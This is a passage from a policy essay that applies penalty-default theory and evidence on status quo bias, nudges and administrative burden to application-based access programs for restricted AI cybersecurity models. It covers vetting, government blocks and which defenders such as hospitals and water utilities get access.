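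A harsh default can also produce almost no disclosure for years. The Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to harm a listed species, including by changing its habitat. In 1982 Congress let them apply for an exemption if they prepared a habitat conservation plan. Few did, because a plan usually cost more than it was worth, approval was at the government's discretion, and enforcement was so patchy that a landowner who quietly went ahead without an exemption was unlikely to get caught.

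This changed in the 1990s, when Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt used the listing of a California songbird to threaten development across several fast-growing counties. Landowners and local governments began negotiating, and by September 2001 the government had agreed to more than 360 plans covering 30 million acres. Applicants had to supply species counts, vegetation types and other local details that officials in Washington could not have gathered themselves.

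Some landowners complained that the process looked like extortion. Karkkainen concedes that the line between extortion and the principled use of a penalty default "is a fine one".

Firms and agencies can also escape a default without revealing much. Federal agencies must write a long environmental impact statement before any project that would significantly affect the environment. Many avoid this by promising measures that make the expected harm less than significant. The environment may benefit, but the public gets a shorter assessment than Congress intended. Courts have not consistently required agencies to keep these promises, and usually nobody checks afterwards whether the measures worked.

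Self-reported information has a similar weakness. Under the Clean Air Act, states write their own plans for meeting federal air standards, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must impose a federal plan on any state that fails to do so. Most states now have approved plans. But the EPA judges them mainly on data the states supply, so a state can submit a forecast that overstates how clean its air will be.

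### Who knows what in an access program

None of these scholars wrote about access to AI models. The facts below about access programs come from the companies and the government, but interpreting them as penalty defaults is an inference from the theory.

| Information | Who has it | Default that gives them a reason to reveal it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's purpose and security | The applicant | No access until someone approves it | Attackers can lie |
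| What the model can do | The developer | No release until the developer supplies test results | Little pressure if all developers face the same delay and customers bear the cost |
| Which attacks are likely | Government agencies, if anyone | Release unless a reviewer objects | The reviewer may not have to give reasons |
| What non-applicants lose | Partly the non-applicants | None of these | Silence can look like lack of need |

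Only some denials by default are meant to make people disclose information. Defense Access has no default user limit and a two-day response target, which suggests that Anthropic wants qualified defenders to opt out of the default denial. A penalty default should encourage this. Specialized Access is closer to a majoritarian default, because Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to manage without it.

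#### What denial draws from applicants

Anthropic could not easily collect the information on its application form from millions of ordinary users, most of whom would have no reason to provide it. Denying access by default gets this information from the people who want the restricted capability.

An attacker wants the same capability as a defender and will give the same explanation. A miller who declares high stakes has to pay for special care, which deters lying, but someone who declares a defensive purpose gets the tool. The program therefore has to ask for evidence instead of relying on the declaration.

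Making the application more expensive does not solve this. In the previous section's invented example, a hospital that got access after two weeks would avoid $48,000 of losses over the remaining 24 weeks. A criminal who expected to collect $200,000 in ransom would be willing to spend far more than the hospital to get approved. If Anthropic kept raising the cost of applying, the hospital would stop applying long before the criminal did.

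Evidence helps only if it is much easier for an honest applicant to produce than for a liar. An established testing firm already has the records Anthropic asks for, while a criminal would have to buy them, forge them or take over a real firm. The check is imperfect, because an honest new firm lacks those records too.

In his theory of altering rules, Ayres argues that lawmakers should consider errors and harm to outsiders as well as the burden of opting out of a default, so the easiest way to opt out is not always the best. If an access program approves an applicant who lied, the harm falls on strangers who had no part in the application.

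Applicants also have less reason to explain themselves if they can get a similar capability elsewhere. The landowners who quietly built on habitat didn't need a conservation plan. Likewise, a security firm that can run GLM-5.3 on its own computers can do much of its work without telling Anthropic anything. Attackers can do the same, so as open models improve, Anthropic may learn less about both groups from its application forms.

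#### What release draws from the reviewer

The June 2 executive order left release as the default, so an agency that knew of a threat making a model unusually dangerous had to act, or the release would go ahead. Such a default puts pressure on a reviewer who fears being blamed for misuse.

Congress put similar pressure on the EPA in 1984, after the agency had spent years failing to set treatment standards for hazardous waste. Congress amended the law to ban land disposal of each category of waste from a fixed date unless the EPA had set a standard for that category. A ban would have disrupted much of the economy, and the EPA met the deadline for every category. Waste companies had reason to help, because they wanted standards they could accept.

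A default puts pressure on a reviewer only if the reviewer dislikes the default outcome. Some permit statutes treat an agency's silence as approval, and Karkkainen points out that an agency that does not mind the permit being granted may stay silent to save itself the work.

In June 2026 officials objected to Anthropic's models and blocked them within days, but Lutnick's letter did not explain why. The release default had given the government a reason to object. It did not make the government disclose much of what it knew, because Commerce could override the default without showing any evidence.

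A release default draws out information only if the reviewer has to give reasons for stopping a release. Without that requirement, a cautious reviewer can easily object to everything, and a developer learns almost nothing about the threat from an objection. Some of the reasons will be classified, and publishing them could help an attacker, but the reviewer could still give them to the developer's cleared staff or to a judge in private.

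#### What a block draws from the developer

Neither an application form nor a government right to object makes a developer reveal what its model can do. Developers publish some of this information voluntarily, as OpenAI did with its Daybreak test results, but a developer that expected bad results could leave them out and release the model anyway.

The June 12 directive reversed the parties' positions, because Anthropic now needed officials' agreement to restore Fable 5. To persuade them, it did some research it might never have done otherwise, such as building the new classifier. Karkkainen thought a harsh fallback could produce this kind of new information.

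Boardman's point about insurers suggests why the pressure was so strong. The block applied only to Anthropic while GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, so Anthropic risked losing customers to its competitors. A rule that delayed every developer equally would be fairer, but it would give each developer less reason to hurry. Customers would then bear much of the burden of waiting, as insurance buyers do in Boardman's account.

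The Clean Air Act sets out clear criteria for when the federal plan applies and how a state can avoid it, which Karkkainen considers important. The directive had no comparable criteria. A company that does not know what will satisfy the government may offer whatever officials seem to want, including concessions unrelated to the original risk. The landowners' complaint about extortion would apply with more force here, because the landowners had a statute to consult.

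### Why nobody hears from the defenders who never apply

In the *Hadley* example, a miller with £200 at stake would have told the carrier, so the carrier can assume that a silent customer has ordinary stakes and treat him accordingly. The administrators of an access program can make the same assumption about people who don't apply only if nearly everyone who needs access applies.

In the earlier invented example, 40% of the 1,000 defenders who would use a capability apply for it. If another 1,000 organizations have no use for it and never apply, then 600 of the 1,600 silent organizations, or 37.5%, would have used it. If 95% of the defenders applied, that share would be just under 5%, and Anthropic could reasonably read silence as lack of interest. At the 40% application rate, that reading would be wrong more than a third of the time. Anthropic could not tell from its own application records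 which rate applied.

A hospital may stay silent because it doesn't need access, nobody there has heard of the program, it expects a refusal, or the one person who could fill in the form is busy. The default penalizes the hospital in every case except the first. But a penalty prompts a party to speak only if that party knows about it. Unlike the miller, who knew what a day without his mill would cost, a hospital that has never used Mythos can't know which flaws the model would have found.

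A default of release unless a reviewer objects does not fill this gap either. The reviewer has a reason to collect evidence of danger, which might justify an objection, but nobody has to show what hospitals would lose if the objection succeeded. The hospitals are not part of the review and may not know it is happening. If the reviewer does not object, the hospitals get access without having to explain what they would have lost, so the reviewer still lacks that information for the next review.

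A developer is better placed than a hospital to get this information. It could compare its applicants with a public register of hospitals, ask a sample of the missing hospitals why they had not applied, and use data from its existing users to estimate what those hospitals were going without. Karkkainen's theory would justify putting the penalty on the developer because the developer can produce the missing information most cheaply. Under the current programs, a developer that never does this research loses only some potential customers, and the smallest hospitals would not be very profitable customers.

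## Evidence that defaults persist

A hospital that never applies for access is leaving a default in place, as many people do. Researchers have studied this habit since the 1980s using questionnaires, payroll records and national donor registers. Most of the well-known studies find it, but the effect often looks smaller when researchers follow people for longer or measure final outcomes instead of sign-ups.

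### Status quo bias in experiments and health plans

*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) reports the first experiments on status quo bias. In a questionnaire, 486 students, mostly first-year MBAs, played individuals, managers or government policymakers. Some chose from a neutral list of two to four options, while others saw the same list with one option described as the existing arrangement. In one question, students inherited either money to invest or a portfolio that already held one of the investments on the list.

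Across the questions, two equations summarized the results:

Share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

Share choosing it when another option is the status quo = 0.83 × neutral share

If half the students would pick an option from a neutral list, about 59% pick it when it is the status quo and about 41% when the alternative is. Unpopular options gain the most from being the status quo. An option with 10% support rises to about 25%, while one with 90% support rises only to about 92%. A hospital that is certain it needs Mythos will therefore probably apply regardless of the default, which matters more for a hospital with a mild preference.

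Another question was closer to the situation of an official who inherits a colleague's decision. It asked students to act as a water commissioner dividing water between a town and nearby farmers during a drought. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when he had given it 300,000. The higher earlier figure led to a higher allocation, but in both cases the students moved a long way from the figure they inherited.

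The students favored the status quo less consistently when it was their own earlier choice. They leased aircraft for an airline in one year and then chose again for the next, with no cost to switching. Only two of the four versions of this task showed a statistically significant bias toward the first year's fleet.

The main finding has replicated fairly well. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the scenarios in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 American participants recruited online, and found strong support for the finding in three of the four scenarios.

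No one paid the students, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real choices. Harvard employees could change health plans every year, but an earlier study found only about 3% did. To check whether the rest were content, Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared new and long-standing members of the same age. Among people aged 52 to 61, about 25% of recent enrollees chose the old Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, versus 50% of those who enrolled before 1980. Some of that gap may reflect good reasons to stay, such as keeping a trusted doctor.

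Employees did switch plans when the new option resembled the old one. After Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version of its plan, 466 members switched to it in the first year, far more than switched to any unfamiliar plan. A hospital may likewise be more willing to turn on an AI feature in a security product it already runs than to apply to a company it has never dealt with.

### Retirement savings

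The best-known field evidence comes from 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that American employers offer. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large company that had started enrolling new employees automatically, at 3% of their pay, unless they declined. Participation was 86% among these employees, compared with 49% among those hired in the year before the change, who had to sign up. Most of the automatically enrolled participants also kept the default contribution rate and the default fund, which few earlier employees had chosen.

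The gap in participation between employees who are enrolled automatically and those who have to sign up narrows as more of the second group join. At a company described in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, participation among employees hired before automatic enrollment rose from about 25% in their first month to about 80% by month 20.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, measured how much people actually saved at nine firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before. They estimated an average gain of 0.6% of income, whereas methods based on the early studies would have put it at 2.6%.

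Part of the difference arises because employees whom the firms did not enroll raised their own contributions over time. Many employees also refused the automatic increases. Earlier research had suggested that about 85% would accept them, but in 21 plans only 43% did so on the first date, and 29% by the third. The rest comes from people changing jobs. Many left before they had a full right to their employer's contributions, and departing employees cashed out 42% of balances.

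Nine firms is a small sample, and acceptance is higher elsewhere. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, about 63% of employees accepted the increase after one year. When Choi and colleagues used Vanguard's rates, their estimates rose but stayed well below the older ones.

For access programs, how fast people catch up matters more than whether they do. An employee who joins a retirement plan 20 months late loses some employer contributions but can still save for decades, while a hospital that applies for access 20 months late misses all of a four-to-seven-month head start over attackers. A default can therefore do most of its damage even if its effect fades within two years.

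### Organ donation

In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where they were not donors unless they signed up, and 42% of them agreed to donate. In a second group, who would be donors unless they objected, 82% stayed donors. In a third group, which had no default, 79% agreed. Since changing the answer took one mouse click, effort cannot explain much of the difference.

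They then compared European countries. Where people had to register as organ donors, between 4% and 28% had done so. Where the law presumed consent, between 86% and almost 100% had not objected. The Netherlands, with a population of under 16 million, had sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but its effective consent rate did not change.

Actual donations differed far less. After controlling for religion, education and transplant infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16%. Families can still object, doctors may hesitate to treat silence as consent, and a hospital must be able to perform the transplant. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many and stresses investment in the health services that recover and transplant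 organs.

Comparisons between countries cannot separate the effect of a default from other differences between those countries. Following the same country before and after a change in the law is a better test, and it has produced less evidence that defaults matter. In 2024, Dallacker and colleagues studied five countries that had switched to presumed consent and found no resulting increase in donations from deceased donors.

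An access program has similar gaps between stages. If Anthropic approved every hospital tomorrow, a hospital on an enterprise plan would still need an administrator to assign the access, and it would need staff with time to fix the problems the model found.

### How large the average effect is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared the same choice under an opt-in and an opt-out default. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points in the studies with a yes-or-no choice.

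The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no clear effect and two were negative. Chance accounts for very little of this variation. Defaults worked better in consumer choices and apparently worse in environmental ones, but most of the differences remain unexplained, so a developer can't assume a 27-point effect in its own program.

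Trials published in academic journals also tend to show larger effects than trials run by government. For *RCTs to Scale* (2020), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the records of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that use behavioral research to improve public services. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or incentives. Nudges raised uptake by an average of 1.4 percentage points in 126 government trials covering 23 million people, compared with 8.7 points in 26 trials from academic journals.

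Much of this gap comes from small studies and selective publication. The typical academic trial had 484 people in each treatment group, compared with about 10,000 in the government trials, and a small trial reaches statistical significance only if its result is large. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academic trials without a significant result had only about a 10% chance of being written up and published. In the 2020 version of their paper, they found that this bias could explain the whole gap. In the version published in 2022, they attribute about 70% of it to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

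The 1.4-point figure excludes trials that changed a default, so it is little help in judging how well defaults work. It is a better guide to what a developer might achieve by sending eligible hospitals a letter or an email, since most of the government trials used letters or emails.

In the earlier invented example, raising the share of defenders who apply by ten points saved them $4.3 million. An increase of 1.4 points would save them about $600,000, and an increase of 27 points would save nearly $12 million. If the new default also admitted more attackers, it would cause losses that these figures leave out.

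#### The dispute over publication bias

In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results on nudges of all kinds and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and cut the average to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. They called the evidence for that category undecided, a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests.

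The methods blog Data Colada objected to averaging such different interventions. Maier and his co-authors accepted in their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles that the variation was important. They had already noted in their original letter that some nudges might work even if the average effect was near zero.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) questions the near-zero average. The correction behind that average assumes that the true effects of nudges spread evenly around their average. Since 91% of the estimates are positive, this assumption implies that researchers obtained many negative results and never published them. They may have, but the same data would appear if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot, in which case the average would be above zero. We can't tell from the estimates alone which explanation is right.

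The blog also reports that the positive effects in the Maier model average 0.26. That average leaves out the negative effects, so it would be positive even if all the effects together centered on zero. The blog's replication estimate is more useful. It comes from a method without the symmetry assumption and predicts that about 72% of the significant positive findings would be significant again in an exact repeat.

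The dispute has continued in narrower fields. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) make a similar adjustment and reach a conclusion much like Maier's.

Defaults probably have an effect in many settings. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked the default studies for publication bias and found, if anything, that large effects were missing, although they warn that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much. For an untested program, it still seems safer to expect an effect well below 27 points.

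### Why a security team might stay with the default

Researchers usually give four explanations for why people keep a default. Each leads to a different prediction about a hospital's security team, and a developer could check most of these predictions against its own records.

| Cause | What a team without access would do | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Put off by the form, stay without access | Applications rise when the form gets shorter |
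| Implied recommendation | Assume the tool is not meant for hospitals | Applications rise when a trusted body advises hospitals to apply |
| Loss aversion | Feel little need for a tool it has never had, but work hard to keep one it has | Members renew far more often than outsiders apply, even with the same form |
| Procrastination | Plan to apply next month, and then the month after | Applications bunch up just before a deadline |

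**Effort.** Jachimowicz and colleagues had two people rate how far each default relied on effort, on an implied recommendation and on people's sense that they already had the default option. Defaults that relied more on the last two had larger effects, but those that relied more on effort did not. This is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because few of the experiments made it hard to leave the default, as real programs do. Chile, for instance, once let people refuse organ donation by checking a box and later required a notarized statement. An application that asks for security attestations takes effort much closer to getting a notarized statement than to checking a box.

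Small costs can also explain large default effects even if people are not biased. Choi and colleagues describe an economic model of retirement saving that combines a one-off cost of $250 for changing a contribution with slow-vesting employer contributions and frequent job changes. Together, these are enough to reproduce the pattern of new employees waiting to join. The employees gain little by joining at once, so they wait until it is worth the trouble. A hospital that expects little benefit from Mythos may be making the same calculation, possibly correctly.

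**Implied recommendation.** People often take a default as advice from whoever set it. Here the advice is unclear, because an analyst who sees a request flagged as a possible cybersecurity risk, followed by an invitation to apply, could conclude either that the tool is available or that the request was improper. Defaults also have less influence on people who distrust whoever chose them, so a team that thinks Anthropic blocks too much may apply more readily than one that respects its judgment.

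Loss aversion means that people generally feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. If it explains why defaults persist, developers should meet more resistance when they withdraw access than when they withhold it from the start, even if a hospital ends up equally exposed either way. *Inertia and loss aversion* (2006) describes a competing explanation, inertia, in which people with no clear preference carry on as before. Inertia could keep one hospital from renewing its access as easily as it keeps another from applying, so comparing renewal and application rates among similar organizations would help distinguish the two explanations.

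Defaults may persist partly because teams procrastinate when they have no deadline. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives outsiders a closing date for ordinary applications, so a hospital loses nothing visible by waiting another week. OpenAI could test this explanation by checking when Daybreak members registered their security keys. If most did so in the last days before October 1, an application deadline might draw in some of the defenders who have been meaning to apply.

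Time to think may weaken all of these effects. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, point out that many default studies find no effect or a negative one. Across the paper's four experiments, including one with a nationally representative sample, the advantage of a default was larger when people had to decide quickly and trivial or absent when they had longer. That is encouraging for a hospital whose security lead sits down to consider applying, but it doesn't help a hospital where nobody has raised the question.

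### Omission bias and the reviewer

Reviewers face defaults too, because doing nothing also produces an outcome. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from an action as worse than equal or greater harm from a failure to act. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied it in 1990 by asking people about a flu that would kill ten in 10,000 unvaccinated children and a vaccine that prevented the flu but could itself kill. Many people would not vaccinate a child even when the vaccine was much less likely to kill than the flu.

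Ritov and Baron found that people were more reluctant to vaccinate when told that the deaths from the vaccine would occur in a particular risk group, even though no test could identify the children in it and the overall risk was unchanged. Similarly, an access reviewer often knows that a few applicants are impostors but can't tell which, and may hesitate more than the overall risk justifies.

Researchers still disagree about how common the bias is. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that the vaccination studies had not shown a general reluctance to act. In their own survey, a clear majority chose to vaccinate when the vaccine and the disease carried equal risks.

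Under denial by default, omission bias predicts slow decisions more than it predicts refusals, because refusing an applicant is also an action. The reviewer can avoid acting by leaving the application open, perhaps with a request for more documents, and the applicant may find a delay harder to contest than a refusal. Under access by default, doing nothing leaves a suspicious user connected, so the same bias predicts that reviewers will cut people off too late.

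Omission bias differs from the fear of blame discussed earlier. A reviewer who fears blame for an attack will want to keep suspicious people out whichever default applies, while one who dislikes acting will tend to leave each person's access as it is. If access is denied by default, both motives discourage approval, so they are hard to tell apart. They conflict if access is granted by default, and a developer could then learn which is stronger from how long its reviewers take to suspend an account after a warning.

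### When a company wants people to leave the default

Lauren Willis, a law professor, showed in her 2013 article *When Nudges Fail* that some defaults barely hold. Her main example is bank overdrafts. In 2010, the US Federal Reserve stopped banks from charging overdraft fees on cash-machine withdrawals and one-time debit card purchases unless the customer had agreed to the service, so the default was no coverage and no fee. Banks earned a great deal from those fees, so they called and wrote to customers, made agreeing easy, and presented the service as protection against a declined card. Many customers agreed, including many of those who overdrew most and had the most to lose.

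Willis concluded that a default set by policymakers will not last if a motivated company opposes it, the company can reach the customer, the choice is confusing and customers are unsure what they want. A developer can easily reach customers by putting an invitation in the message that blocks a request. The choice among tiers, models and plans is also confusing, and a hospital that has never used Mythos can hardly be sure what it wants.

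It is less clear whether developers oppose the default. They earn money when customers use their models, and a security team that keeps meeting refusals may switch providers. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose these defaults themselves, while the Federal Reserve imposed one on the banks. A serious misuse would also damage trust in the developers and might lead to new government restrictions. A bank that signed up a careless customer collected another fee and faced no comparable risk.

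Because small hospitals bring in little revenue, the companies would probably make exceptions to the default for the organizations best able to deal with it and keep it for those least able. OpenAI's $1 billion commitment to subsidized access partly offsets this, because it is a public promise. No public figure shows how much either company earns from restricted access, so outsiders cannot measure the incentive.

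Incentives change when the government sets the default. A developer that wants to sell a restricted model is then in roughly the same position as the banks were, with a strong incentive to steer customers around the restriction if the rule leaves room to do so. The June directive left almost no room, because Anthropic could not restore access merely by persuading its customers to ask for it.

Willis also found that a default may fail to restrain the very people it is meant to restrain. Denying access by default keeps out many hospitals and other defenders who are too busy or only mildly interested to apply. It gives very little protection against a determined criminal who expects a large ransom, so vetting has to keep such attackers out.

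### Organizations, experts and officials

Nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals making choices for themselves. The students who played managers had no employer to answer to, and the staff in the health plan and retirement studies were choosing their own benefits. None of these studies involved security teams deciding whether to apply or reviewers deciding whether to approve applications.

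Organizations may well do better, because they can assign the job to someone, set a reminder and ask a lawyer to read the form. Some hospitals also belong to groups, such as Health-ISAC, that could tell them a program exists.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected real decisions to show more status quo bias than their questionnaire did, partly because organizations add pressure to keep existing policies and partly because people become committed to past choices. Their students also always saw the alternatives listed. Samuelson and Zeckhauser noted that in ordinary life, someone first has to notice that there is a decision to make.

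Organizations also need several people to act before they can depart from a default, whereas an individual can choose a health plan alone. If a hospital's account owner, the developer's reviewer and the hospital's administrator each have an 80% chance of doing their part within a month, and those chances are independent, all three will do so only about 51% of the time.

Defaults also influence experts. In 2016, Mitesh Patel and colleagues reported that a Pennsylvania health system changed its electronic prescribing software to select the generic version of a drug unless the doctor checked a box. The share of prescriptions for generics rose from about 75% to 98%. Doctors opted out more often for one thyroid drug, for which many of them preferred the brand. This fits the earlier finding that defaults have the least influence on strong preferences. But a prescription takes seconds and most of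 these doctors had little reason to object, so the result may not carry over to access reviewers, who may spend days on a file and could face serious consequences for a mistake.

There is even less evidence on officials. DellaVigna and Linos found only one trial that changed a default in the government records they collected, and they explain that institutional constraints largely rule out such changes. The water commissioner question suggests that an official's decision can depend on a predecessor's, but the people who answered it were students.

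Anthropic and OpenAI could produce better evidence than this from their own programs. For example, either company could send a partly completed application to half of a group of eligible hospitals and the ordinary form to the other half, then compare how many in each half applied, were approved and were still using the model six months later. The test would not require looser vetting.

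## Which defenders get through the application process

Anthropic and OpenAI have said how many organizations they have admitted but little about which ones. Most of those publicly named are large American companies. Neither company has published how many applicants it refused, so outsiders can't calculate an approval rate for hospitals or any other group.

### Who has access so far

Access to Glasswing was initially by invitation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 12 launch organizations, including Anthropic. Ten are technology or security companies, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. The other two are JPMorganChase, a bank, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit. All 12 are headquartered in the United States. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organizations that build or maintain critical software.

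In June, Anthropic selected about 150 more members, in more than 15 countries. It listed power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the industries it was adding, but did not say how many members came from each. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* names two, Netskope and Rubrik, citing unnamed sources. Both sell cloud security or data management. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting Mythos, so some may not have been using it that month.

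OpenAI presented its program as the more open one. In April, it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". By September 3, OpenAI counted thousands of defenders across 2,000 "approved organizations and workspaces". A company with several workspaces may appear in that figure more than once.

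| Program | Number admitted | Known about them | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, April 2026 | 12 named, including Anthropic, plus more than 40 others | The 12 names | Names, sizes and countries of the rest |
| Glasswing, June 2026 | About 150 more, subject to security checks | More than 15 countries, five added industries | Numbers per country or industry, sizes |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | No figure in its help pages | Requirements for each tier | Applications, approvals and refusals |
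| OpenAI's Daybreak, September 2026 | 2,000 organizations and workspaces | Members include security companies, defense organizations and law enforcement | Number of separate organizations, sizes, countries |

In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the true number is 200,000, Glasswing's 200 or so members and OpenAI's 2,000 organizations and workspaces make up about 1%, even if none overlap. This count excludes individual members of both companies' programs and everyone in Anthropic's verification program, so the real share is higher, but probably still small.

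### When a tedious application helps

A burdensome application can be useful. In 1982 the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that an agency that can't tell who needs a benefit can sometimes find out by making it tedious to get. If people have to queue for an hour for free food, a well-paid worker will stay away and a hungry person without a job will wait. The queue wastes people's time, but it can be worth having because more of the food goes to those who need it.

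The argument depends on the burden being lighter for the people a program is meant to help, but in an access program it may well be heavier for them. Suppose an application takes 20 hours of a security team's time. That is 0.25% of one week's work for a bank with 200 security staff working 40-hour weeks, and 25% for a hospital with two. The hospital could therefore give up on applying even if it needs Mythos more than the bank does.

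Research on public benefits gives some support to both sides. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li (2019) studied the closing of US Social Security Administration field offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10% and the number of recipients fell by 16%. If the closings had mainly deterred people with weak claims, the number of recipients would have fallen by less than applications did.

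To see why, suppose an area had 100 applicants, half of them successful. If an office closing led to ten fewer applications, there would be eight fewer awards. (Some of those eight people may have applied without help and failed.) The actual losses were largest among people with little education, low earnings and conditions of moderate severity. Crowding at the remaining offices seemed to deter people more than the longer journey did, which is a reason to worry about Anthropic's backlog of Red Team applications.

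Vivi Alatas and colleagues (2016) got a more encouraging result from an experiment in 400 Indonesian villages. In some villages, officials used an asset test to enroll poor households in a cash program automatically, while in others, households had to go to a sign-up point and apply before taking the same test. Recipients were substantially poorer where people had to apply, mostly because better-off households expected to fail the test and didn't apply. Making it even harder to apply, for instance by moving the sign-up point farther away, did not improve the selection.

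This supports having some kind of application but doesn't show that it should be long. The screening also relied on households correctly guessing whether they would pass. A company that does no security work can probably tell from Anthropic's published requirements that it would fail. A Red customer that wants GPT-6 Cyber has no published criteria to judge itself against, so it may not apply even if it would qualify.

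Helping people apply can also bring in those who need the benefit less. Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo (2019) ran an experiment with older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but had not enrolled. Enrollment was 6% among people left alone, 11% among those who received information about the program, and 18% among those who were also offered help with the application. But the people who enrolled because of the information or the help were healthier and had higher incomes than those who enrolled unprompted. The hospitals missing from access programs may likewise gain less, on average, than the ones that got in without help.

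All three studies concern individuals. The closest evidence on organizations comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave US businesses forgivable loans during the Covid-19 pandemic. John Eric Humphries, Christopher Neilson and Gabriel Ulyssea (2020) surveyed small businesses and found that the smallest were less likely to know about the program and less likely to apply. Those that applied did so later, waited longer and were less likely to be approved. Because the money was first come, first served, applying late reduced a business's chance of getting any. A hospital that applied late for early access would similarly lose part of a head start of a few months.

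### Utilities, hospitals, maintainers and researchers

*Administrative Burden* (Herd and Moynihan, 2018) divides the burden of dealing with a program into learning about it, meeting its demands, and enduring the stress or stigma of going through it. These burdens vary from one defender to another.

For a small water utility, the largest obstacle is probably learning about the program and what it offers. The US has roughly 50,000 community water systems. Most serve fewer than 3,300 people, and many have no security staff who would notice an announcement from Anthropic. Small utilities also write little software, so somebody would have to explain how a model that finds flaws in code could help them. A developer can address this by approaching utilities directly. After attacks on US water systems this year, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access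 and technical help, so the utilities did not have to discover the program themselves. OpenAI says teams used this help to review system configurations as well as code, and to test fixes, without interrupting the water supply.

A large hospital system has lawyers and compliance staff who routinely fill in forms like Anthropic's, so it may find the process only inconvenient. A rural hospital is more likely to get stuck on details. Anthropic treats a customer's Claude account and its developer account as separate organizations, and approval for one does not carry over to the other, so a hospital that uses both has to apply twice. The hospital may also have to discuss the required data retention with whoever is responsible for patient privacy.

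Open-source maintainers, who look after free software that other programs depend on, should in principle have an easier time because they can apply for Defense Access as individuals. But the identity check excludes anyone unwilling to show a company their passport to do volunteer work, which probably includes some of the maintainers who work under pseudonyms. Many of the rest already receive more bug reports than they can handle, so lack of access is not their main problem.

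Independent researchers can apply the same way, but they can't get Red Team Access. Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument doesn't justify that rule, because an ordeal sorts people by how much they want something, while a flat exclusion turns away all independent researchers regardless of skill. The rule depends on the claim that Anthropic can hold an organization to its security promises more easily than it can hold a person working alone.

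### How a few recipients can protect many users

A short membership list is less of a problem if the members fix software that everyone else runs. A hospital that uses Firefox gets Mozilla's repairs in an ordinary update, even if it doesn't know about Mythos. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical severity.

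Proponents of differential access call organizations like these "keystone defenders". They run or supply technology that huge numbers of people depend on, and they have the staff to use a dangerous tool safely. Giving them access first protects many people while putting few copies of the capability at risk.

An invented example shows how strong this argument can be. A software supplier serves 5,000 hospitals, and flaws in its product account for 10% of each hospital's risk of a serious attack. With Mythos, the supplier can remove half of those flaws, and 60% of the hospitals install the fixes in time. The total reduction in risk is equivalent to making 150 hospitals completely safe (5,000 × 10% × 50% × 60%). If a single hospital with its own access could cut its risk by 30%, the developer would have to admit 500 hospitals to match the reduction from admitting one supplier.

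Even so, each of the many hospitals that benefit in the example gets at most a 5% reduction in risk, because 90% of its risk comes from elsewhere. If only 10% of the hospitals install the fixes in time, admitting the supplier is worth about as much as admitting 83 hospitals.

The keystone argument is also mainly about who should get access first. Its proponents give top priority to both big suppliers and critical organizations with weak security, such as many infrastructure operators. They include the latter partly because big suppliers have commercial reasons to adopt these tools anyway. A program that served only the suppliers would therefore leave out half of the group they recommend prioritizing.

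### Where the patches run out

Finding flaws has been much faster than fixing them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by its own counts, few of the results led to fixes. Openwall (2026), which hosts an open-source security mailing list, recorded the figures on Anthropic's dashboard for May 22. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed the company's records again when Glasswing was nearly five months old.

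| Open-source flaws | May 22 | Nearly five months in |
|---|---|---|
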